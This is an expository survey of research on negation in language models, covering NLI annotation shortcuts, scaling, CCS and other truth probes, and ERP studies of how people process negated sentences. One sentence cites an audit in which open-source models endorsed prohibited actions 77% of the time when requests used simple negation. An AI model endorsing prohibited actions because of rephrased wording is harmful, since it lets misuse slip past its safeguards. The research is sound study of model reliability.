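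The models' rankings of possible words for a sentence and for its negation usually had a correlation above 0.85. A reviewer asked whether any two similar sentences would correlate this highly, so Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of affirmative sentences about different subjects, such as where Einstein was born and where Newton was born. With two exceptions, the rankings for these pairs correlated less. Changing the name altered the predictions more than adding "not" did, which strongly supports the idea that models follow the words that carry the content.

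Another of their experiments supports the same idea without using negation. They put a stray word in front of a sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can", and BERT-large completed it with "talk". The added word changed the answer even though "Talk?" is not an assertion. When the stray word was a plausible wrong answer, BERT-large usually failed on more than 60% of the facts it had completed correctly before.

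Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text for models to learn negation from, so they trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial corpus with equal numbers of sentences like "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training but only 20% of new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. They concluded that negation is hard to learn from word prediction but easy to learn from labelled examples. The claim about word prediction is doubtful, because the model did just as badly on new affirmative sentences and so had trouble generalising at all.

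### "Not" as a sign of contradiction

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Adding "not" is an easy way to contradict a sentence, and many workers did that or something similar.

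Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in a hypothesis were strong signs of a contradiction. Three of the best NLI models of the time scored 92–93% on the examples this classifier got right, but only 69–73% on the rest.

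Consider the premise "Young man walking dog" and the hypothesis "The man is not walking a dog". The correct label is contradiction. A careful reader sees that the premise supports the content of the hypothesis, then reverses the verdict because of the "not". But a model can reach the same label by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains a "not", and then it doesn't matter what the man is walking. Replacing the dog with a cat shows the difference:

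| Hypothesis | Correct label | "Not" always means contradiction | "Not" ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is walking a dog. | entailment | entailment | entailment |
| The man is not walking a dog. | contradiction | contradiction | entailment |
| The man is walking a cat. | contradiction | contradiction | contradiction |
| The man is not walking a cat. | entailment | contradiction | contradiction |

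The shortcut in the third column is right three times out of four, and it does even better on a test set with few sentences like the last one. It gives "not" plenty of weight, but only as another word with its own associations. The "not" doesn't act on the content in either faulty column.

The cat example comes from Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*. They examined 100 pairs containing negation from each of three NLI collections. Deleting the negation would leave the correct label unchanged in 48% of the SNLI pairs, 52% of the MNLI pairs and 76% of those from RTE, an older and smaller collection. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a shirtless man performing with a baton, and the hypothesis is only that a man is doing something with a baton, which follows whether or not he has a shirt on.

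Hossain and colleagues then added "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both in 1,500 pairs, and annotators labelled the 4,500 results. RoBERTa, the best of the three models they tested, fell from 91.6% on the original SNLI pairs to 51.9% on the new ones. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 56.5%. On MNLI, RoBERTa fell from 87.9% to 66.7%, even though almost a quarter of MNLI's sentences contain a negation. Training on 70% of the new pairs raised its score on the rest from 52% to 75% for SNLI, but only from 64% to 67% for MNLI.

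*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) tests whether models recognize that negation can reverse entailment. "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants", because flowers are plants. With "not" in both sentences, the direction reverses, so "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". The paper introduces MoNLI, a set of 2,678 pairs of this kind, and uses it to test a BERT model trained on SNLI. The model scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on the pairs with it.

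SNLI has only 38 training examples with a negation in both sentences, so the model had little to learn from. Adding about 18,000 such examples from MNLI barely changed the results. But after further training on some of the negated MoNLI pairs, BERT scored 90.0% on negated pairs whose substituted words were not in that training, and its SNLI score hardly changed. It had been trained on "not" with "tree" and "fruit" and could now handle "not" with "dog" and "building", which a model that had only memorised word pairs could not do.

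### Larger models and negation

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023) found in *Language models are not naysayers* that larger next-word predictors of the time did not make fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. They gave models sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a type of" and measured how much of the probability on the most likely words went to completions like "medicine", which make the sentence false. This error score was low for every GPT-Neo model, but it rose with size from the smallest, which has 125 million parameters. It was higher still for GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On NLI pairs with negation, size made almost no difference.

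Training to follow instructions helped much more, though only on some tasks. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with such training, scored 64% on negated SNLI pairs, where GPT-3 had scored 27%. On completions like the one about ibuprofen, it did slightly worse than GPT-3. It scored only 47% on MoNLI, where guessing gives 50%. Truong and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT inferred "animal" from "dog" even in negated sentences, where that inference is invalid. They warned that their results might not hold for newer models, since ChatGPT did well on a small sample of the hard examples.

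The smallest model's success can be explained simply: a model that doesn't associate ibuprofen with medicine won't wrongly say that ibuprofen isn't a medicine. Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this point in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. Their test uses two-choice questions such as "Child does not want?", where the options are "love" and "marriage" and the right answer is "marriage". The smallest GPT-3 model scored 54% and the largest 33%, far below chance. In a series of GPT-3 models with further training, accuracy fell with size and then recovered in the later versions, forming a U-shaped curve. When the prompt included worked examples with their reasoning, accuracy mostly rose with size.

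Zhang and colleagues explain all three patterns with two skills that grow at different rates. One is answering the original question, without the "not", which improves steadily as models grow. The other is telling the negated question from the original, which stays at chance for a long time and then rises quickly. If t₁ is the accuracy on original questions and s is the probability that the model treats the negated question differently, its accuracy on negated questions should be

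t = t₁·s + (1 − t₁)·(1 − s)

A model with s = 0 gives its usual answer to the negated question, so it is right only when its usual answer is wrong, and t = 1 − t₁. Better knowledge then makes it worse. The formula can also be written as

t = (1 − s) + (2s − 1)·t₁

which shows that knowledge begins to help once s passes one half. Zhang and colleagues compute s from a model's accuracy at telling the two kinds of question apart, so that 50% accuracy gives s = 0 and 100% gives s = 1. Putting their figures for the further-trained GPT-3 series into the formula gives the fourth column here:

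| Model | Original questions | Telling negated from original | Negated questions, predicted | Negated questions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | 51% | 50% | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 14% | 31% |
| davinci, version 2 | 94% | 95% | 85% | 56% |
| davinci, version 3 | 95% | 99% | 93% | 71% |

Zhang and colleagues wanted the formula only to reproduce the U shape, and it does, but it overestimates the accuracy of the two later versions. Version 2 could almost always tell a negated question from the original but answered only 56% of the negated ones correctly, so recognizing a negation and using it to answer seem to be different skills.

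Zhang and colleagues also tested why the second skill comes late. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a verdict such as "This does suggest it is good" or "This does not suggest it is bad". When 0.01% of the verdicts were negated, larger models did worse on negated verdicts. At 0.1%, performance on them fell and then rose with model size, and at 1% larger models did better. Their explanation is that training improves a model on common cases first and on rare ones later.

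Ordinary English has far more negation than that. Hossain and colleagues found it in 9% of Wikipedia sentences and 28% of sentences in books. A general shortage of negation is therefore unlikely to be the cause. It is more probable that particular negated statements are rare, since people seldom write that a robin is not a tree.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer models have largely solved some of these tasks. By 2023, the later versions of GPT-3 answered 98% of Zhang and colleagues' negated questions correctly when given worked examples. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences from rules with exceptions, such as "Birds fly". Models that scored above 90% overall generally handled the inferences involving negation well, except that GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three of the patterns when given no examples. Weaker models varied so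 much, and in such different ways, that the study found no general failure tied to negation.

Recent models still make other negation errors. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found that models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 respond to questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" with the answer to the un-negated question in 37–71% of cases. They do this more often when they are confident of that answer, as the toy formula predicts.

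*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested whether models can infer what follows from statements about how likely something is. Accuracy changed greatly when a negation was written as a prefix instead of as the word "not", even though the meaning was the same. A model with a general grasp of negation should treat the two forms alike. The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation.

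Some recent publications study older models. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*, reported many made-up answers from LLaMA-2-chat, Vicuna and Orca-2, all from 2023.

Current models generally do well when they have premises to reason from or can work step by step. They do worse when they must give a short answer immediately and the obvious answer is wrong. Associations between words should cause the most errors under those conditions.

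Prompting can recover some of the loss. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) found that warning models about negation or giving them a persona raised accuracy by up to 3% overall, and by up to 25% on questions they class as "distractor negation". Within a family of models, accuracy also correlated more closely with the amount of attention on negation words than with model size. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if models often give "not" too little weight.

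### Wrong answers and missing representations

Defenders of separate representation can accept all these results. A model that answers wrongly may have failed to represent polarity, or it may have failed at another step between reading the sentence and producing the output. Version 2 of davinci could recognise negated questions that it then answered wrongly. The Apertus base model gave wrong answers about negated statements that a probe on its vectors could sort. A warning in the prompt doesn't explain negation to a model, so if the warning helps, the model could already handle some of those sentences.

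Geiger and colleagues gave an example of better evidence in their study of how BERT handles MoNLI. A program can solve MoNLI in two steps, by working out how the two substituted words are related (flowers are a kind of plant) and then reversing the result if there is a "not". If BERT does the same, some vector should hold the relation before it is reversed. Probes could read this relation at almost all of the 36 places the team tested, and did much worse on control tasks with random labels.

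The team then chose one promising place and swapped its vector between every pair of examples, about seven million swaps. They found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap changed the answer, or left it alone, exactly as it would in the two-step program. Even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely by chance. These groups cover less than a tenth of MoNLI, so they are evidence of a partial match. The team ran the swaps only on the BERT that had trained on negated pairs, not on the version that scored 2.2%, which might have lacked the two steps or had them without using them.

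To show that a failing model doesn't represent polarity, a researcher would have to find that no probe can distinguish new negated sentences from affirmative ones at any layer, at or after the "not". That is very unlikely for current models, because probes easily detect polarity in LLaMA-2. The claim that models underweight polarity is more plausible and easier to test. A researcher could take sentences that a model gets wrong, strengthen only the polarity component of its vectors, and check whether the answers become right without changing the facts the model relies on, such as Paris being in France. If the answers become right, the model represented the negation too weakly. If they stay wrong, the problem is in how the model combines the negation with the content.

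## The view that truth probes read something other than truth

Both of these views assume that a probe that separates true statements from false ones has found how the model represents truth. Sceptics reply that many other properties nearly always accompany truth, such as whether most people believe a statement or whether textbooks contain it. A probe could detect one of these instead and still pass the usual tests. If the sceptics are right, nobody has yet found a truth value inside a language model, and it is too early to ask whether the model represents it separately from polarity.

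### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without relying on people to label statements as true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses negation instead. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two answers is right. A linear probe turns the model's vector for each version into a number between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

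(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term penalises a probe whose two numbers don't add up to 1. The second stops it from answering 0.5 to everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Swapping the two numbers leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They also subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No", to keep the probe from just learning which word came last.

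Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. When a prompt began with several wrongly answered questions, UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. So the model's vectors contained something more stable than its answers. Burns and colleagues took this to be knowledge, because they expected few other features in a model to reverse when the answer does.

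### Other features that reverse

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of words and 0 for the rest. A probe could output h for the "Yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "No" version. The first term of the loss is then (h − (1 − (1 − h)))², and the second is the square of the smaller of h and 1 − h. Both are 0, so this probe has the lowest possible loss, although its answers depend only on whether the number of words is even.

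The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that such a probe can be linear. A linear probe would need a direction for the exclusive-or of h and the answer, but Marks's experiments with "Alice:" and "not" suggest that models often have such directions.

Farquhar and colleagues then showed that CCS does find other features in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews that ended with the verdict "positive" or "negative". Before the verdict they inserted the opinion of an expert called Alice, which they chose at random. For a positive review, the possibilities are:

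| Alice's opinion | Verdict at the end | Verdict is correct | Verdict agrees with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | yes | no |
| negative | negative | no | yes |

The last two columns both reverse whenever the verdict does, so the loss does not distinguish them. CCS and two other methods that need no labels predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's sentiment badly. Even adding a random word at the end, either "Banana" or "Shed", reduced accuracy on the reviews to 50%, and many CCS probes predicted perfectly which word had been added.

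In a subtler version, example answers showed that Alice, an anti-capitalist, always answers wrongly when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer on new texts about companies. With a model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" occurs twice, so these experiments don't show that the model represents what Alice believes. The vectors did contain the right answer, because logistic regression with labels worked well in all the experiments, but something else was more prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption that fails here. Subtracting the averages removes the most conspicuous difference between the two versions,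 and CCS then assumes that the next most conspicuous difference is knowledge.

A better consistency test might rule out random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could rule out other people's beliefs. Representing what various political groups and cultures believe would help a model predict internet text. Each group's beliefs are also roughly consistent, so a group that accepts a claim tends to reject its negation.

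### Truth probes on negated facts

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tried CCS on plain statements and their negations, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. The loss was low, but accuracy was only 50–57%. At the last layer, the probe had learned to detect "not", giving affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true.

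Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, because it gives the two groups of vectors the same centre. A linear probe then cannot separate them, but a non-linear probe can still use differences in how the groups are spread out. *Still no lie detector for language models*, the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, notes that only the non-linear probes learned to detect negation. The linear probes found directions that had a low loss but were uncorrelated with truth.

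Levinstein and Herrmann also rebuilt a probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, a small neural network trained on labelled statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. They tested it on a topic left out of its training, then on negations of statements about that topic. For another test, they expanded the training data to include that topic and about 550 negated statements about a different one.

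| Statements, layer | Affirmative | Negated | Negated, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Science, fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Science, eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| Companies, last | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Companies, fourth from last | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| Companies, eighth from last | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

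In five of the six cases, the probe trained without negations did worse than guessing, as we would expect if it partly followed t_P. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes that anything we call a model's beliefs should be logically consistent, or nearly so. These probes are far from consistent. If the negated statements are a fair sample, a probe that is right about 82.6% of statements and 40.8% of their negations must classify a statement and its negation as both true or both false at least 41.8% of the time.

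Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probe had found a property that only coincides with truth on its training data. They list candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". More varied data can eliminate some of these. But researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and on those statements truth and accepted opinion almost always agree.

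### When a state deserves to be called a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann separately argue that even a probe that was never wrong might not show what the model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what he believes, and he buys shares according to his own bad predictions. In the same way, the verdicts a probe extracts from a model's vectors can be accurate but play no part in what the model does.

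They therefore adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses the state to do its task, and the state can misrepresent the property. On this account, a belief is a state that represents truth. Accuracy on labelled statements is evidence only for the first condition. Patching and steering can provide evidence for the second. The third concerns errors, such as a model treating a common misconception as true, and a probe selected for agreeing with human labels is badly suited to finding them.

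Levinstein and Herrmann think that whether language models have beliefs is mostly an empirical question, and that existing probes haven't answered it. They reject the argument that a system which only predicts words cannot track truth, pointing out that an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies.

### True, false and neither

A statement about a town the model has never encountered raises a different problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that most truth probes rest on three mistaken assumptions:

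- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line. This forces every statement into one or the other, even when the model has no information about it.
- Human labels match what the model has learned. A map shows that Bissau is not in Congo, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for a verdict.
- The last token holds the verdict. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that ordinary probes also gave confident verdicts at words like "the" and "city", before the sentence had claimed anything.

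Their own probe examines every token, finds the few that matter, and classifies the statement as true, false or neither. They tested it on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. The "neither" statements contain invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary probes often classified these confidently as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. The new probe could identify them and transferred better to other topics.

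The researchers conclude that models have a separate signal for "neither". But the names in these statements are invented, so the signal may reflect that "Staakess" is an odd string of letters rather than that the model has no evidence about a real town. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the statements are stand-ins and need further validation.

They also conclude that truth and falsehood are not opposites. They compared the direction that separates true statements from all others with the one that separates false statements from all others. The pair had an effective rank of 1.93, where 1 would mean that both directions lie on one line and 2 that they are at right angles. However, adding a "neither" class can produce this result by itself. If true statements are at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and the rest at (0, 1.73), the three groups are equally far apart, and true and false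 are exact opposites along the horizontal axis. But the "true" and "false" directions must also point away from the third group, so both tilt downwards and the angle between them is 120° instead of 180°. The high rank therefore shows that two categories are too few, but not that truth and falsehood lie on different axes.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether models use these directions. They shifted the vector just before the word that completes a statement, such as "Latvia" after "The city of Riga is in", and measured how much more this affected the right word than a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.439 for their direction, 0.411 for the one from Bürger's team and 0.155 for a simple difference of means. The directions from two quite different probes therefore affected the right word in particular, which counts against the idea that truth probes only pick up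 features the models don't use.

### Other tasks and altered wording

If a model had one general representation of truth, probes for it should point in the same direction whatever the subject. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to tell whether a model's own answers were correct on seven datasets, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. The cosine similarity between probes from different datasets was mostly below 0.5. It exceeded 0.7 for two sets of general-knowledge questions, and each of those probes worked well on the other's questions. Across pairs of probes, similarity correlated at 0.59 with how well they transferred.

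"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for this. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and two random directions in the main model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. Many of the probes may therefore share a weak component. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use as few dimensions as possible, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their dimensions. But when several dimensions carry similar information, which of them a sparse probe uses may be almost arbitrary.

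Their experiments with mixtures of tasks are harder to explain away. A probe trained on six tasks did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself, and no weighted sum of the six tasks' separate probes matched that probe either. A more complex probe with 16 small networks did no better.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, changed only the form of the statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered the words in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated the statements into French and Spanish, or negated them. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so no probe had to transfer from one form to another. The study covered ten models from four families.

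Probes on Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form. The scores fell as the model assigned lower probability to the text, and about as fast on questions the model answered correctly. The decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested, and almost absent for Gemma-3 4B. Haller and colleagues conclude that models recognise truth mainly in text that resembles their training data.

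Typos are weak evidence for this, since a model that cannot make out a garbled name does not know what the sentence is about. Translation is better evidence. It made the text no less probable but lowered the scores more than the other changes would lead us to expect. (Errors by the translation program might explain part of this.)

### Whether the probes are to blame

Defenders of truth directions can reply that a failed probe proves little, because training picks one of the many directions that fit its examples, and another might have worked everywhere. This is a good answer to the negation test. When Haller and colleagues trained a non-linear probe on negated statements, negation did not hurt its performance, and they attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than the model. Levinstein and Herrmann included some negated statements in their further training, but these made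 up only about 3% of the data. They also looked only at the last few layers.

The reply also explains the film review results, where probes trained with labels succeeded. It does not refute the proof by Farquhar and colleagues that consistency under negation is not enough to identify truth. Researchers who use a method that relies on this consistency therefore need another reason to think they have found the right feature.

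Azizian's results partly hold up. A single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did almost as well as the seven separate ones, so one direction can work for all seven. But that direction could be a sum of seven unrelated ones, in which case it would work on an eighth task only by luck.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, investigated whether probes fail to transfer because they learn shortcuts such as answer length, because they are too simple, or because models have no common signal to find. They added the word "True" or "False" to a model's own answer and trained a probe to detect whether the added word was appropriate. The added word was appropriate as often after long answers as after short ones, so a probe could not succeed using length alone. Probes trained this way only on trivia questions reached AUROCs of 0.68–0.74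 on one new dataset and 0.57–0.68 on another, and beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that a common signal exists and that a single direction misses part of it. The transfer is real, though modest. But the design doesn't exclude shortcuts, because a non-linear probe can combine the answer's length with the added word, "True" or "False". If short answers are usually correct, "True" is usually appropriate for a short answer and "False" for a long one. The task also favours non-linear probes, since whether the word is appropriate is an exclusive-or of the word and the answer's correctness.

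A poor choice of probe is a weaker explanation for the results on altered wording. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each alteration and tried both linear and non-linear probes, so the truth signal itself seems to weaken in unusual text. The evidence for a "neither" signal also doesn't depend on probes failing to transfer, and the doubt about it concerns the invented names.

Any probe, however well it transfers, may be tracking popular belief or another stand-in for truth. One way to check is to test it on common misconceptions, which are widely believed but false. Haller and colleagues included TruthfulQA, a set of questions about such misconceptions, and their probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.75 on its original wording. A probe that tracked only popular belief would not score that high, but these probes had trained on questions from the same set and could have learned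 how its true answers tend to be phrased.

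## Whether people represent the denied content first: evidence from brain recordings

People easily understand "Paris is not in France", so they are a useful comparison for models that sometimes seem not to. Many psychologists have thought that readers first represent Paris as being in France and only then apply the "not". If that is right, a system can represent the denied content for a while and still understand the sentence, so traces of that content inside a model would not show that the model has missed the negation. Other psychologists think readers use "not" as soon as they reach it. To test these views against each other, researchers need to measure how readers respond within a few tenths of a second of a single word.

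### Four kinds of sentence

Electrodes on the scalp can record the brain's electrical response to an event, such as a word appearing on a screen. The average of this response over many such events is called an event-related potential (ERP). One part of it, the N400, is a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word. Kutas and Hillyard described it in 1980, using sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks". The word "socks" produced a larger N400 than a sensible ending did.

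Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983), in *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, used this response to study negation. People saw a sentence in pieces ("A sparrow", "is not", "a vehicle") and pressed a button to say whether it was true. The sentences were of four kinds:

| Sentence | Truth | Are the nouns related? | N400 at the last noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sparrow is a bird. | true | yes | smaller |
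| A sparrow is a vehicle. | false | no | larger |
| A sparrow is not a bird. | false | yes | smaller |
| A sparrow is not a vehicle. | true | no | larger |

Affirmative sentences alone can't show whether the N400 follows truth or the relation between the nouns. Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements have the same problem. In this experiment, the negated sentences showed that the N400 follows the relation between the nouns, because from about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last noun, the response to a true negated sentence looked like the response to a false affirmative one.

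### The two-step account

Fischler and colleagues explained their result with a model that psychologists had developed from response times. On this model, a reader represents "A sparrow is not a vehicle" as

false(is a(sparrow, vehicle))

In "A sparrow is not a vehicle", the inner part is the supposition that a sparrow is a vehicle, and the outer part denies it. In this account, the reader compares the inner part with what they know before dealing with the denial. Sparrows and vehicles don't match, so the N400 is large with or without the "not". Content and polarity are also separate in this account, since the same inner part could appear without the denial.

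Rück, Dudschig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks*, describe an early version by Clark and Chase, for sentences about pictures. The reader starts with the answer "true", compares the sentence with the picture one component at a time, and switches the answer at every mismatch. If the picture shows a star above a cross, the switches are:

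| Sentence | Mismatch in order | Mismatch in polarity | Switches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The star is above the cross. | no | no | 0 | true |
| The cross is above the star. | yes | no | 1 | false |
| The star is not above the cross. | no | yes | 1 | false |
| The cross is not above the star. | yes | yes | 2 | true |

Each switch takes time, so people should judge true affirmative sentences faster than false ones, and true negations more slowly than false ones. Their response times often show this pattern. Critics objected that the model describes only how people check a sentence after they have understood it. But a similar pattern appeared when Barbara Kaup and colleagues asked people only whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture, which doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true.

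Later experiments used pictures to test what readers have in mind at different moments. In a 2006 experiment, Kaup's group showed people a sentence such as "The door is not open" and then a picture of an open or a closed door. People responded faster to the closed door when the picture came 1,500 milliseconds after the sentence, but not when it came after 750 milliseconds (summarised in *Negation and the N400*, Dudschig, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2018).

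Lüdtke and colleagues recorded ERPs in a similar experiment in 2008. People read "In front of the tower there is no ghost" and then saw a picture of a tower with a ghost or with something else. When the picture appeared about 250 milliseconds after the sentence, the N400 was smaller for pictures of whatever the sentence had mentioned, even if the sentence had denied it was there. When the delay was 1,500 milliseconds, the response also depended on the negation.

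These results are incomplete evidence for the two steps. The result at 750 milliseconds shows that readers were not yet helped by having a closed door in mind, not that they pictured an open one. *The Post-verbal Effect of Negators in Mongolian Contradictory Negations* points out that evidence for an early picture of the denied situation came from a delay of 250 milliseconds and from other sentences. One of these was "There was no eagle in the sky", which leaves open where the eagle was, whereas a door that isn't open must be closed. The apparent effect of time may therefore be due to the type of sentence.

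Lüdtke's experiment avoids this problem by varying the delay for the same kind of sentence. But its result at the short delay has a simpler explanation. Reading the word "ghost" makes a picture of a ghost easier to process, and this could happen without the reader supposing that there is a ghost in front of the tower.

### When a denial has a point

People normally deny things that someone might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish". They rarely say that a sparrow is not a vehicle, because nobody would think it was. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, suspected that the two-step evidence came from the oddness of the test sentences. They call a negation pragmatically licensed if it would be natural to say in a real conversation.

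They wrote sets of four sentences and asked 30 students to rate how true and how natural each one was. From these they chose the 120 sets with the most natural true negations and the 120 with the least natural. Other students then read the sentences while the researchers recorded ERPs. These readers did not have to judge whether anything was true, and 24 of them provided usable data. The table gives an example of each kind of sentence, with the average naturalness of its kind on a scale from 1 to 5:

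| Sentence | Truth | Naturalness | N400 at the last word shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| With proper equipment, scuba-diving is very safe… | true | 4.02 | smaller |
| …is very dangerous… | false | 1.38 | larger |
| …isn't very dangerous… | true | 3.90 | smaller |
| …isn't very safe… | false | 1.36 | larger |
| Bulletproof vests are very safe… | true | 4.02 | smaller |
| …are very dangerous… | false | 1.13 | larger |
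| …aren't very dangerous… | true | 1.93 | larger |
| …aren't very safe… | false | 1.26 | larger |

For the scuba-diving sentences, the N400 depended on whether the sentence was true, with or without "not". Readers must have combined "isn't" with "dangerous" within about 400 milliseconds, which would not be possible if they always had to represent the sentence without the negation first. For the bulletproof-vest sentences, true and false negations produced similar responses.

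The two-step account predicts a larger N400 for true negations than for false ones in both halves of the table, but neither half shows this difference. Nieuwland and Kuperberg suggest that Fischler's readers responded to very strong associations, such as the one between "robin" and "bird", which would mask any effect of the negation. "Bulletproof vests" and "safe" are much less closely associated. Nieuwland and Kuperberg also accept that people may process negation in two stages in some circumstances.

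Across the table, naturalness predicts the size of the N400 better than truth does. Every kind of sentence rated 3.9 or higher had a smaller N400, and every kind rated below 2 had a larger one. This is partly because the students were told to rate false sentences as unnatural. But the pattern also suggests that the N400 reflects how well a word fits what someone might sensibly say, which for ordinary statements is usually something true.

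In *Contrary to Expectations*, Albu, Tsaregorodtseva and Kaup (2021) ran six experiments on reading and response times to test what makes negative sentences as easy to process as affirmative ones. Putting "Contrary to expectations" before "John hasn't eaten the soup" didn't help, although the phrase implies that somebody expected John to eat it. The extra difficulty disappeared when participants read a longer story that explicitly included his parents' expectation that he would eat the soup, and the phrase also helped when it was part of a longer story.

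### From plausible denials to predictable words

Several later experiments also found that adding "not" did not change the N400. In their first experiment, Dudschig and colleagues used sentences of the form "Zebras (or ladybirds, or thoughts) are stripy", with and without "not". The N400 averaged −1.21 microvolts for zebras, −2.54 for ladybirds and −2.98 for thoughts, and negation did not alter this pattern. "Stripy" produced a larger response in the true sentence "Ladybirds are not stripy" than in the false sentence "Zebras are not stripy". The second experiment tested whether readers need more time to process the negation before they reach the important word, so it put the negation at the start, as in "It is not true that ladybirds are stripy". The result was the same, so presenting the negation earlier does not by itself change the N400.

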